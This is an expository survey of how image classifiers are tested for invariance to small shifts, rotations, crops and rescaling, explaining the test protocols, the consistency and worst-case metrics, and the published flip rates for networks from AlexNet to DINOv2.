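# Small translations, rotations and crops as invariance tests for image classifiers

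## How the tests are made and what they measure

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "otter". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until its output matches the labels on a large set of example pictures. The network scores every label on the list and predicts the one with the highest score.

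An invariance test checks whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when somebody moves, turns, rescales or crops the picture a little. A person would treat a photograph of an otter and the same photograph shifted one pixel left as the same picture, but classifiers quite often give the two different labels. The rate depends on the classifier and on seemingly minor details of the test, such as what fills the gap behind a moved picture, how the software computes the colours of a rotated one, and whether the tester counts one random shift or the worst of several hundred.

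### The pictures

Most of the tests use one of three public collections, the largest of which is ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) how they took photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had online workers check them against 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition holds 1,431,167 photographs. Each has a single correct label, even if it shows several things. For all the test photographs and some of the training photographs, annotators also drew a tight box around every instance of the labelled object.

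CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on). Of these, 10,000 are for testing, 1,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of a 28 by 28 field (*The MNIST Database*). Every digit in the collection is therefore centred, and the training set contains none that are three pixels off centre.

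One pixel is 3 percent of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than half a percent of the width of the 224-pixel image that an ImageNet classifier typically receives.

Photographs come in all shapes, so software first has to bring them to the classifier's input size. For an ImageNet test image, it usually resizes the photograph so that the shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues point out in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) that the central crop works well because photographers tend to put the important thing in the middle. For a square photograph, the crop keeps 77 percent of the area and removes a 16-pixel margin from each side.

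That margin is the only source of real pixels for shifting the picture, and it allows 33 × 33 = 1,089 window positions. The recipe varies, though. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, a very common test model, and its *resnet50* page gives a resize to 256 for the older set and to 232 for the newer. With 232, the margin shrinks to 4 pixels and the number of positions to 81.

### Moving a picture

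A crop shift moves the crop window within the margin left by resizing. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resize an image to 256 by 256, take a 224 by 224 window, and move its centre one pixel to the right. The window loses its leftmost column of pixels and gains a new column on the right, and everything between slides over by one. They liken this to turning a camera by a tiny angle. It is the most realistic of the shifts because no pixels are invented or blended, though the content does change at the edges. A one-pixel shift replaces only 224 of the 50,176 pixels, but large shifts replace many more. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) compares windows up to 32 pixels apart in each direction. Two windows at opposite corners of that range differ in about a quarter of their content, so the paper warns that no method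 can guarantee perfect agreement there.

Besides testing a crop shift, Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tried to avoid losing part of the photograph. They shrank it until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, pasted it at a random place on a black field of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved the pasted copy by one pixel. Both versions contain the whole photograph, but about four fifths of the input (for a square photograph) is black, with a hard border that few training pictures have. They therefore ran another version in which a simple inpainting routine replaced each black pixel with a weighted average of its non-black neighbours. This softens the border, but the pixels outside the photograph are still artificial.

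The choice of method affects the results, since ResNet-50 changed its answer about three times as often on the black field as under the crop shift. Either the networks perform worse on small objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, or the sharp border itself disrupts their predictions. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

A cyclic shift moves an image without losing or adding pixels, because those pushed off one side reappear on the other. For an image of H rows and W columns, the new pixel at row h and column w is the old one at row (h − Δh) mod H and column (w − Δw) mod W. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, used cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10 because no information is lost at the edge, so any failure comes from the network itself. The drawback is a seam where opposite edges of the image meet. For example, shifting a landscape downwards puts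 a strip of grass above the sky. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, note that such artifacts are unnatural in any photograph that does not repeat periodically, and also test crop shifts.

The tests also shift images by fractions of a pixel, which requires blending neighbouring pixels. With bilinear interpolation, the most common method, a half-pixel shift replaces each pixel with the average of two neighbours. This usually blurs the image slightly, but it turns a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes uniformly grey. Fractional shifts can also happen unintentionally. For example, shifting a 448-pixel square by one pixel and then shrinking it to 224 pixels produces a half-pixel shift.

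### Turning and rescaling

Rotation loses pixels, invents pixels and blends nearly all the rest. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the picture about its centre by an angle θ and then shift it by δu and δv pixels. A pixel at (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then shifting it by (3, −2) moves the pixel at (60, 40) to a position between pixels. The cosine is 0.98481 and the sine 0.17365, so u′ = 59.09 − 6.95 + 3 = 55.14 and v′ = 10.42 + 39.39 − 2 = 47.81. In practice the software works backwards. For the new pixel at (55, 48), it undoes the shift and the rotation and arrives at (59.89, 40.21) in the old picture, which lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation then blends the four in two steps, one horizontal and one vertical,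 as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Here about 70 percent of the new colour comes from the old pixel at (60, 40), 19 percent from (60, 41), 8 percent from (59, 40) and 2 percent from (59, 41).

Other interpolation methods include nearest-neighbour, which copies the closest original pixel and leaves jagged edges, and bicubic, which blends a larger neighbourhood of pixels. The choice of method can affect the test result. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports that networks trained against the worst bilinear rotations remained more vulnerable to nearest-neighbour rotations, even though the angles were the same.

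Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees inside a fixed frame pushes 15 percent of it out of view and leaves empty corners of the same total area. Engstrom and colleagues fill these corners with black. This is harmless on MNIST, where the background already has the value 0, but it adds four black triangles to a photograph. To check whether the lost corners explained the errors, they padded the pictures with black before rotating them, so that nothing left the frame, and trained networks on the padded pictures. The networks still failed under rotation, so the missing corners do not account for the failures. The filling does have an effect of its own, because accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black padding and tested with mirror padding, which fills the gap with a reflection of the picture, or the other way round.

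JPEG compression leaves a subtler trace, a faint grid of 8 by 8 pixel blocks that turns with the picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated. One network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved the rotated test pictures again as JPEGs, which largely overwrote the grid. When Woehrer stamped a grid at 20 degrees to the content, two such networks followed the grid on 97 percent of the pictures. The experiment shows that a network can pick up a signal in a rotated picture that people would not notice. But training rewarded these networks for using the grid, because it revealed the angle they had to estimate. Object classifiers are not rewarded in this way, and the experiment does not show that ImageNet classifiers react to the grid.

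Rescaling an image disturbs its edges less. Azulay and Weiss enlarged their pasted photograph from 100 to 101 pixels, which keeps all the content but recomputes almost every pixel by blending. The effect of larger changes of scale also depends on how networks are trained. Networks learn from random resized crops, and Touvron and colleagues estimate that an object appears on average only 0.80 times as large in the standard test preparation as it did in training. They add that a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, has no predictable response to a change of scale and must learn one from examples.

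### Invariance and equivariance

Write f(x) for the label a classifier gives to picture x, and T for a transformation. The classifier is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every picture x.

A program F is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, so that F(T(x)) = T(F(x)). A program that draws an outline around the otter should be equivariant, because the outline should move five pixels to the left when the otter does, whereas a program that only names the animal should be invariant. Convolutional networks can use equivariance to produce invariance. Their inner layers produce maps of where certain features occur, and if those maps move exactly with the picture, averaging each map over all positions gives numbers that do not change. In most real networks the maps do not move exactly with the picture, for reasons explained by sampling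 theory.

Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, including random noise. A partially invariant system does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. Tests on ordinary photographs can rule out full invariance, but either kind of system could score well on them.

### Three numbers

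Real classifiers are invariant for some images and not for others, so testers count how many images pass the test. Let S be the set of allowed transformations, let y(x) be the correct label of image x, and let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Consistency = average over all x, and over all T in S, of 1{f(T(x)) = f(x)}

Worst-case robustness = average over all x of the minimum over T in S of 1{f(T(x)) = f(x)}

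Worst-case accuracy = average over all x of the minimum over T in S of 1{f(T(x)) = y(x)}

Shifman and Weiss describe the first measure in words as the probability that a shift changes the output, but their formula, like the one here, gives the probability that the output stays the same. They call the second measure "adversarial robustness", since an adversary could pick the worst shift for each picture. Michaeli and Soudry call the third "adversarial accuracy". A flip rate is one minus the consistency.

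Suppose S contains the eight one-pixel shifts: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals. If a prediction survives seven of them, the picture adds 7/8 = 0.875 to the consistency total and 0 to worst-case robustness, because one failure is enough. Four pictures show how far the measures can drift apart:

| Original prediction | Shifts it survives | Consistency | Worst-case robustness | Worst-case accuracy |
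|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wrong | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.94** | **0.50** | **0.25** |

Michaeli and Soudry report that one small network had an ordinary accuracy of 70.4 percent and a consistency of 83.7 percent under cyclic shifts, but a worst-case accuracy of only 50.9 percent over all cyclic shifts of up to six pixels. Adding transformations to the tested set can lower worst-case accuracy but cannot raise it, so the figure means little without the size of the set.

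Consistency figures from different papers are not always comparable either. Zhang compares two randomly shifted copies with each other instead of comparing one copy with the original. The picture that keeps its label under seven of eight shifts scores 0.875 when each copy is compared with the original. Counting the original, eight of its nine versions get one label and the ninth gets another, so two independent random draws agree with probability (64 + 1)/81, or 0.80.

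A classifier can also be highly consistent but useless. If it answers "airplane" to every picture, no shift or rotation changes its output, so its consistency and worst-case robustness are both 100 percent. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures are airplanes, is only 10 percent. Zhang plots consistency against accuracy for this kind of comparison, and a consistency figure quoted alone deserves some suspicion.

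### The assumption about the label

All of these measures assume that the transformation is label-preserving, meaning that the original label is still correct for the new picture. Consistency is calculated without using the correct label at all. If a transformation changes what the picture shows, a classifier that correctly changes its prediction scores lower than one that keeps its original prediction.

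The assumption can fail when the object leaves the frame. A tight crop may show only a detail of the object, as Touvron and colleagues observe of zoomed test crops, or miss it altogether. Shifman and Weiss guard against this by testing only on pictures whose labelled object stays fully visible in every crop. This precaution matters little for one-pixel shifts, but it is necessary for random crops that keep only a tenth of the picture.

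A rotation can also change the correct label when orientation carries the meaning. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, even if the whole digit stays in the frame.

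## Predictions under fixed and random small changes

The simplest invariance test applies a small change, either fixed in advance or drawn at random, to a large sample of images and counts how many predictions change. Because the change is not chosen to alter predictions, the count estimates how often an ordinary movement of the camera or crop window alters a classifier's output.

### One pixel, four ways

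Azulay and Weiss ran the best-known early version of this test in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018, revised 2019). They showed 1,000 ImageNet pictures to each of six ready-made convolutional networks, three from Keras and three from PyTorch, under four protocols. The first crops a random square from the photograph, as in ordinary training, and resizes it, then repeats this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. The other three shrink the photograph and paste it on a larger background. One then shifts it by one pixel on a black background, another shifts it by one pixel on an inpainted background, and the third enlarges it by one pixel on a black background.

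Azulay and Weiss counted changes in the predicted label, also called the top-1 prediction. They also recorded how far the probability of the original top label moved, on average. That guards against a test in which every change is a near-tie tipping over. For the PyTorch networks, the crop and black-field results were:

| Network | Top-1 changes, crop | Top-1 changes, black field | Mean change in probability, crop | Mean change in probability, black field |
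|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6.2% | 18% | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 20% | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.8% | 19% | 4.5 points | 7.9 points |

The often-quoted "up to 30 percent" comes from Keras. Its ResNet-50, which has the same design as PyTorch's but separately trained weights, changed its top-1 prediction on 29 percent of the black-field pictures and 14 percent of the crops. The rate for one architecture under one protocol can therefore more than double depending on which trained weights are used.

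Several differences between the protocols tend to make predictions more stable under the crop protocol. Its pictures are like those the networks trained on, whereas training rarely included thumbnails on a black field. Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble its training pictures. The crop shift is also often less than a pixel at the network's input, because the window moves one pixel on the original photograph, before resizing. If the square is 336 pixels wide, the input moves by only two thirds of a pixel. On the black field, the shrunken photograph moves by a full pixel, or 1 percent of its width.

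In the table, going from crops to the black field roughly triples the number of changed labels but at most about doubles the mean change in probability. This would be expected if the networks were less confident on the small pasted pictures, with the top two labels closer together, so that a modest change in the scores swapped them more often. Shrinking the photograph to 100 pixels removes detail, which would have this effect even without a border.

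Nobody trained these networks on thumbnails, so the 6 percent is the better estimate of how they behave in ordinary use. That matters less for the claim Azulay and Weiss wanted to test, which was that convolution makes a network insensitive to position by design. Failure on one kind of picture is enough to refute that claim. With 1,000 pictures, a measured rate of 6 percent has a margin of error of about one and a half points either way.

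### Sliding, turning and zooming in sequence

A single one-pixel shift is unusual in practice, because cameras move continuously. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) therefore tests classifiers on sequences of small changes. Its ImageNet-P collection turns each ImageNet validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In the translation sequences, the image slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. Other sequences rotate the image, tilt it (a slight three-dimensional change of viewpoint) or change its scale, in small steps from frame to frame. Six further kinds of sequence cover noise, blur, weather and brightness.

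For m sequences of n frames each, where x(i, j) is frame j of sequence i, the measure is

flip probability = 1 / (m(n − 1)) × the sum, over all i and over j from 2 to n, of 1{f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1))}

In words, it is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide by the flip probability of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and call the result the "flip rate", so a published ImageNet-P flip rate of 44 percent means 44 percent of AlexNet's figure and not 44 percent of frames. They also publish AlexNet's own values, which makes it possible to convert back. The table gives the converted figures, in percent of neighbouring frames:

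| Network | Ordinary error | Translation | Rotation | Tilt | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 11.3 |

The columns are not comparable because the test's designers chose the step sizes for zoom and rotation separately. Within each column, the predictions of more accurate networks usually flip less often, but not always. Under translation, VGG-19's predictions flip slightly less often than ResNet-50's despite its higher error, and adding batch normalisation (a layer that rescales a network's internal signals during training) made VGG-19 more accurate but slightly less stable.

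A flip rate of 4.8 percent per frame adds up to an average of about one and a half label changes over a 30-step sequence, in which the object drifts 30 pixels across the frame. For the scale sequences, the average is more than three. Because the measure compares only neighbouring frames, a label that changes at frame 10 and never changes back counts as one flip, even though every later frame disagrees with the original label.

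Later scores on ImageNet-P are hard to interpret because training distortions have come to overlap more with those in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test's own distortions, but they allowed random cropping, which overlaps with translation. Later training recipes went further. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) used training distortions that include rotation and horizontal and vertical shifts, and it notes the overlap with the benchmark. A good score from such a network shows that training on rotations and shifts helps with rotations and shifts, but it is no longer evidence about how the network handles movements it wasn't trained on.

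### What the "40 percent" counts

Shifman and Weiss returned to one-pixel crop shifts in 2024 with much stronger models. They drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures at random from those whose labelled object lies inside every 224-pixel crop of the 256-pixel picture. The object must therefore fit within the central 192 by 192 pixels, which excludes close-ups and objects near the edge.

The models included a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training, OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 do not produce ImageNet labels by themselves, so Shifman and Weiss added a linear classifier on top of DINOv2's output. For OpenCLIP, they gave each test image the label of the most similar stored images.

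They then asked two separate questions about each shift. One is whether the label changes. The other concerns the model's internal description of the picture, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers. They used this description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether the shifted picture retrieved the same one. Each question has a version for a random shift and a version for the worst shift of up to a given size. The table gives the percentage of changes, calculated from their results:

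| What changes | Under | Model | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | a random shift | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| | | OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| | | DINOv2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Label | at least one shift | ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| | | OpenCLIP | 14.6 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| | | DINOv2 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
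| Nearest stored picture | a random shift | ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 36.6 |
| | | OpenCLIP | 18.0 | 23.8 | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| | | DINOv2 | 15.2 | 20.7 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Nearest stored picture | at least one shift | ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 74.9 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| | | OpenCLIP | 43.0 | 64.7 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| | | DINOv2 | 37.6 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 73.1 |

The abstract reports that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation for approximately 40 percent of test images. That figure corresponds to the 37.6 percent for DINOv2 and the 43.0 percent for OpenCLIP near the bottom of the table, which are the shares of images for which some one-pixel shift changes the nearest stored image. The 40 percent figure is almost six times the rate at which some one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label, and about sixteen times the rate for a random shift.

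The nearest-picture measure is very sensitive. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, so a photograph of a golf ball is compared with 1,300 other golf balls, and two of them may be almost equally close to it. A tiny change in the description can then change which one is nearest. The measure records that the nearest picture changed, but not how far the description moved. Shifman and Weiss chose it because other systems increasingly take these descriptions as input, and for an image search engine a different top result matters. For a classifier, the label rows are the relevant ones.

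Flip rates seem to follow accuracy more closely than training set size. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion examples but flips as often as a ResNet-50, though the comparison is a little unfair to OpenCLIP because its labels come from looking up neighbours. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network with ordinary supervised ImageNet training, flipped on 2.1 percent of random one-pixel shifts, slightly less often than DINOv2. Both of these models are among the most accurate in the comparison.

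With DINOv2, the probability of the right label also rises and falls regularly as the window slides. Shifman and Weiss trace this oscillation in one example, a photograph of a black widow spider, to the design of vision transformers. These networks first cut the picture into a fixed grid of squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every square.

### Rotation, zoom and the flips that accuracy hides

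For rotation and zoom, the fullest set of figures on ordinary ImageNet pictures measures accuracy, not flips. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, applied one fixed change at a time to all 50,000 validation pictures and tested two ResNets and two vision transformers. For three of the four, the change in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, was:

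| Change to every picture | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Shift right by 2% of the width | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Shift right by 10% of the width | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Rotate by 5 degrees | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Rotate by 10 degrees | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Enlarge by 20% | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Shrink by 20% | −1.9 | −1.4 | −2.8 |

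Rotating by 10 degrees in the opposite direction gives almost the same losses. Maheshwari complains that researchers publish new architectures based on gains smaller than these. The losses grow quickly with the angle. ResNet-50 loses 6.7 points at 25 degrees and 15.3 at 45, which is no longer a small rotation.

The small shifts look almost harmless in this table, which seems hard to square with flip rates of 5 percent and more. The explanation is arithmetic, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, set it out clearly. Compare the predictions for each picture before and after the change. Let h be the share of pictures that go from right to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

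fall in accuracy = h − r

flip rate = h + r + w

Corrections offset harmful flips in the change in accuracy but add to them in the flip rate. In Maheshwari's test, the 2 percent shift (four or five pixels on a 224-pixel input) reduced ResNet-50's correct answers by a net 112 out of 50,000. Shifman and Weiss found that a random shift of up to five pixels changes the same architecture's prediction on 7.6 percent of pictures. At that rate, about 3,800 of the 50,000 predictions would have changed. The two tests use different pictures and possibly different weights, so this is only a rough indication of how many predictions can change while accuracy stays nearly the same.

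Whether the hidden flips matter depends on the use. Someone who sorts a million holiday photographs once cares about accuracy, and the flips that correct errors make up for those that introduce them. But if someone compares the labels of two nearly identical pictures to detect a scene change, every flip will be a false alarm.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Flip rates have fallen for the best models up to DINOv2. The starting point is fairly secure, because PyTorch's ResNet-50 or a similar one had similar flip rates in three tests with different images and procedures: 6.1 percent (crop protocol), 4.8 percent (ImageNet-P translation) and 5.5 percent (random one-pixel crop shift). On the last test, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L have less than half ResNet-50's flip rate.

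Nobody appears to have repeated the one-pixel label count on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, or on SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. The evidence for DINOv3 is indirect. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) moved the transformer's grid of squares by half a square sideways, downwards and both at once, and measured how much the network's description of the same point in the picture varied over the four grid positions. The variance was about 40 percent lower for DINOv3 (0.000082) than for DINOv2 (0.000140). A raw variance depends on the overall scale of the numbers as well as on their stability, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that DINOv3 is more stable.

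Ercan's main experiment averages the outputs from the four grid positions, which should help a network little if its output hardly depends on the grid's position. On a task of matching locations between two pictures, averaging added 3.75 points to DINOv2's accuracy and only 0.96 to DINOv3's. On labelling every pixel, DINOv2 gained more on one dataset (1.39 points against 0.76), and the two gained almost equally on another. This fits with DINOv3 being the steadier network, but none of these tasks involves classifying whole pictures.

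*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested ten CLIP-type models under several kinds of change. The largest SigLIP 2 model had an accuracy of 62.4 percent on translated pictures, 58.6 percent on rotated ones and 36.9 percent under changes of scale. These accuracies give an informative ranking of the changes, but given the arithmetic above, the number of predictions that flipped remains unknown.

Some recent tests count changed predictions in other kinds of model. Michaeli and Soudry measured two sizes of XCiT, a transformer with convolutional layers, under random cyclic shifts. The Small version changed its label on 8.6 percent of pictures and the smaller Nano version on 16.3 percent. Shifts by half a pixel changed slightly more labels (10.2 and 18.0 percent). These rates are higher than those for ResNet-50 under crop shifts, but a cyclic shift can be large and leaves a seam through the picture,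 so the difference is not evidence that stability has worsened. The larger and more accurate of the two XCiT networks was again more stable.

Older designs are still in use, and researchers are still fixing them. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, shifted pictures from 160 ImageNet classes by up to 50 pixels and measured the relative loss of VGG-16, whose last layers are tied to fixed positions. The mean relative loss was 0.09, and it fell to 0.05 when they replaced those layers with an average over all positions. To avoid black borders, they tiled copies of each picture and moved the window over them. For a translation, this gives the same result as a cyclic shift, including the seam where opposite edges meet.

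*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 pictures with multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions about altered versions of the pictures. The answer changed on 6.2 percent of cyclically shifted versions, 6.5 percent of padded or cropped ones, 7.9 percent of rescaled ones and 12.2 percent of rotated ones. For about 17 percent of the pictures, the answer changed on at least one shifted version.

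Here too, predictions changed in both directions. Shifting turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, a net loss of 76 from 1,312 changes. Rotation was more one-sided, turning 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right. Wani and colleagues also tested larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families and found that they were more accurate but their predictions were no more stable, the opposite of the pattern among pure image classifiers.

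The 6.2 percent and ResNet-50's 5.5 percent come from different tasks, with a handful of options in one case and 1,000 labels in the other, so their closeness doesn't show that eight years brought no progress. Wani and colleagues also assume that altering a picture never changes the right answer, but a shift that wraps one side round to the other may change the answer to a question about where something is.

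### Which pictures flip

A rough check using the table from Shifman and Weiss suggests that DINOv2's flip rate of 2.4 percent comes mostly from a small share of pictures. If each of the eight one-pixel shifts, counting diagonals, flipped the label with a probability of 2.4 percent, independently of the others, about 18 percent of pictures would have at least one flip. The measured share is 6.6 percent, so on these pictures roughly three of the eight shifts must change the label on average. The figures for ResNet-50 and OpenCLIP also work out at about three.

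More than nine in ten pictures keep their DINOv2 label whichever way the window moves by one pixel. The rest are close to a boundary between two labels, and a shift in almost any direction may change their label. This also explains why accurate models change labels less often, as they have fewer pictures near a boundary. If a user uploads one photograph to a DINOv2 classifier, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that a one-pixel difference in framing would have produced another label. For a photograph near a boundary, the chance is more than 1 in 3, but the user cannot tell from a single prediction whether the photograph is near one.

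Larger shifts can move more pictures across a decision boundary. Moving a picture by up to nine pixels in each direction allows 360 different shifts. A random one of these shifts flips DINOv2's label 4.1 percent of the time, but 15.8 percent of pictures have at least one shift that flips the label. A test that tries a single random shift per picture therefore misses about three quarters of the pictures whose label some shift in this range would flip.

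## Searching for the worst rotation and translation

A single random shift or rotation often fails to fool a classifier even when others would, so some researchers try many on the same picture and record whether any of them changes the classifier's answer. The earliest of these searches measured how far a picture has to move before the answer changes.

### The smallest change that alters the label

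Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label. For that they needed a common scale on which to compare, say, a rotation of 5 degrees with a shift of two pixels, and they chose the amount by which the pixels change along the way. Comparing only the first and last pictures would not do. Once a thin object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further adds nothing to the difference. So they pass from the original to the transformed picture in tiny steps, add up the pixel differences between neighbouring steps, and take the shortest such path. The score of a classifier f on a picture x is

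score(x) = the minimum, over all T with f(T(x)) ≠ f(x), of d(x, T(x)) / ‖x‖

Here d is the length of the path, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A higher average score means a more invariant classifier.

Their program searches a grid of settings, with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. It tries the grid points in order of distance from the original and stops at the first one that changes the label.

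Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in invariance. On MNIST, a small convolutional network and a classifier using fixed, hand-designed filters had almost the same error rate (0.7 and 0.8 percent), but their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a network cut its error only from 25.0 to 22.7 percent but raised its invariance score strongly. For CIFAR-10 images with average or lower scores, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly see the difference between the original and the transformed version that changed the label.

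They found much lower scores on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and concluded that invariance is harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. Some of the gap may come from the measure. The same one-pixel shift counts as a longer distance on MNIST, because moving a thin white stroke on a black background changes a larger share of the picture's total brightness than moving a smooth photograph does. A score of 1.5 also can't be converted back into degrees or pixels.

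Each extra kind of transformation multiplies the number of grid points, which slows the search. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the grid with ManiFool, an algorithm that follows the gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels would most quickly reduce the current label's lead over a rival label. ManiFool keeps only the part of that direction that an allowed transformation can produce, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several rival labels and returns the smallest transformation it has found.

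With shifts, rotations and rescaling all allowed, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 29.5 seconds for Manitest, and the transformations it found were less than 1 percent longer on average. With shifts alone, it saved almost no time, and its transformations were 9 percent longer.

This speed made it possible to test ImageNet networks. Within a family, deeper networks needed larger transformations to change their labels, but this did not always hold between families, since ResNet-18 was less invariant than VGG-16, which has fewer layers. In one example, a barely visible transformation made AlexNet label a horse as a "basset", a breed of dog.

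### A fixed set of 775 transformations

Engstrom and colleagues posted their study in December 2017, a month after ManiFool, and published it in 2019. They found ManiFool's distances hard to interpret, so they set limits in degrees and pixels instead. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on their 299-pixel ImageNet pictures.

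Their most thorough search measures worst-case accuracy over a grid of 775 settings, which combine five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart. A search that needs less computation tries 10 random settings and keeps the worst. They also tried a gradient search, which starts from a random setting and adjusts the angle and both shifts over 200 steps.

For networks with standard training, the percentages of test pictures classified correctly were:

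| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| One random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| One random shift and rotation together | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst shift on the grid | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Worst rotation on the grid | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
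| Worst combination on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Rotation does more damage than shifting on all three datasets, but the rotation limit is looser. A 30-degree rotation moves the middle of each edge by about a quarter of the image's width, while the largest shift moves everything by a tenth in each direction.

On MNIST, the worst shift lowers accuracy by 9.5 points and the worst rotation by 28.3, but the worst combination lowers it by 73.3. At least a third of the digits must therefore be classified correctly under every shift and every rotation on the grid separately, but misclassified under some combination of the two.

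An ImageNet picture is classified correctly after one random transformation 63 percent of the time. If the results of ten tries were independent, about 1 percent of pictures would be classified correctly every time, but in the ten-try search 48 percent are. Failures therefore concentrate on particular pictures, as they do for one-pixel shifts. Testing 775 settings instead of ten lowers the figure to 31 percent, so there are also many pictures on which only a few settings fail.

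The accuracy measured by grid search is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that caused errors in the ImageNet networks, they found scattered groups with safe angles in between. A network that is right at 10 and 12 degrees may be wrong at 11, and a grid that skips 11 would miss the error.

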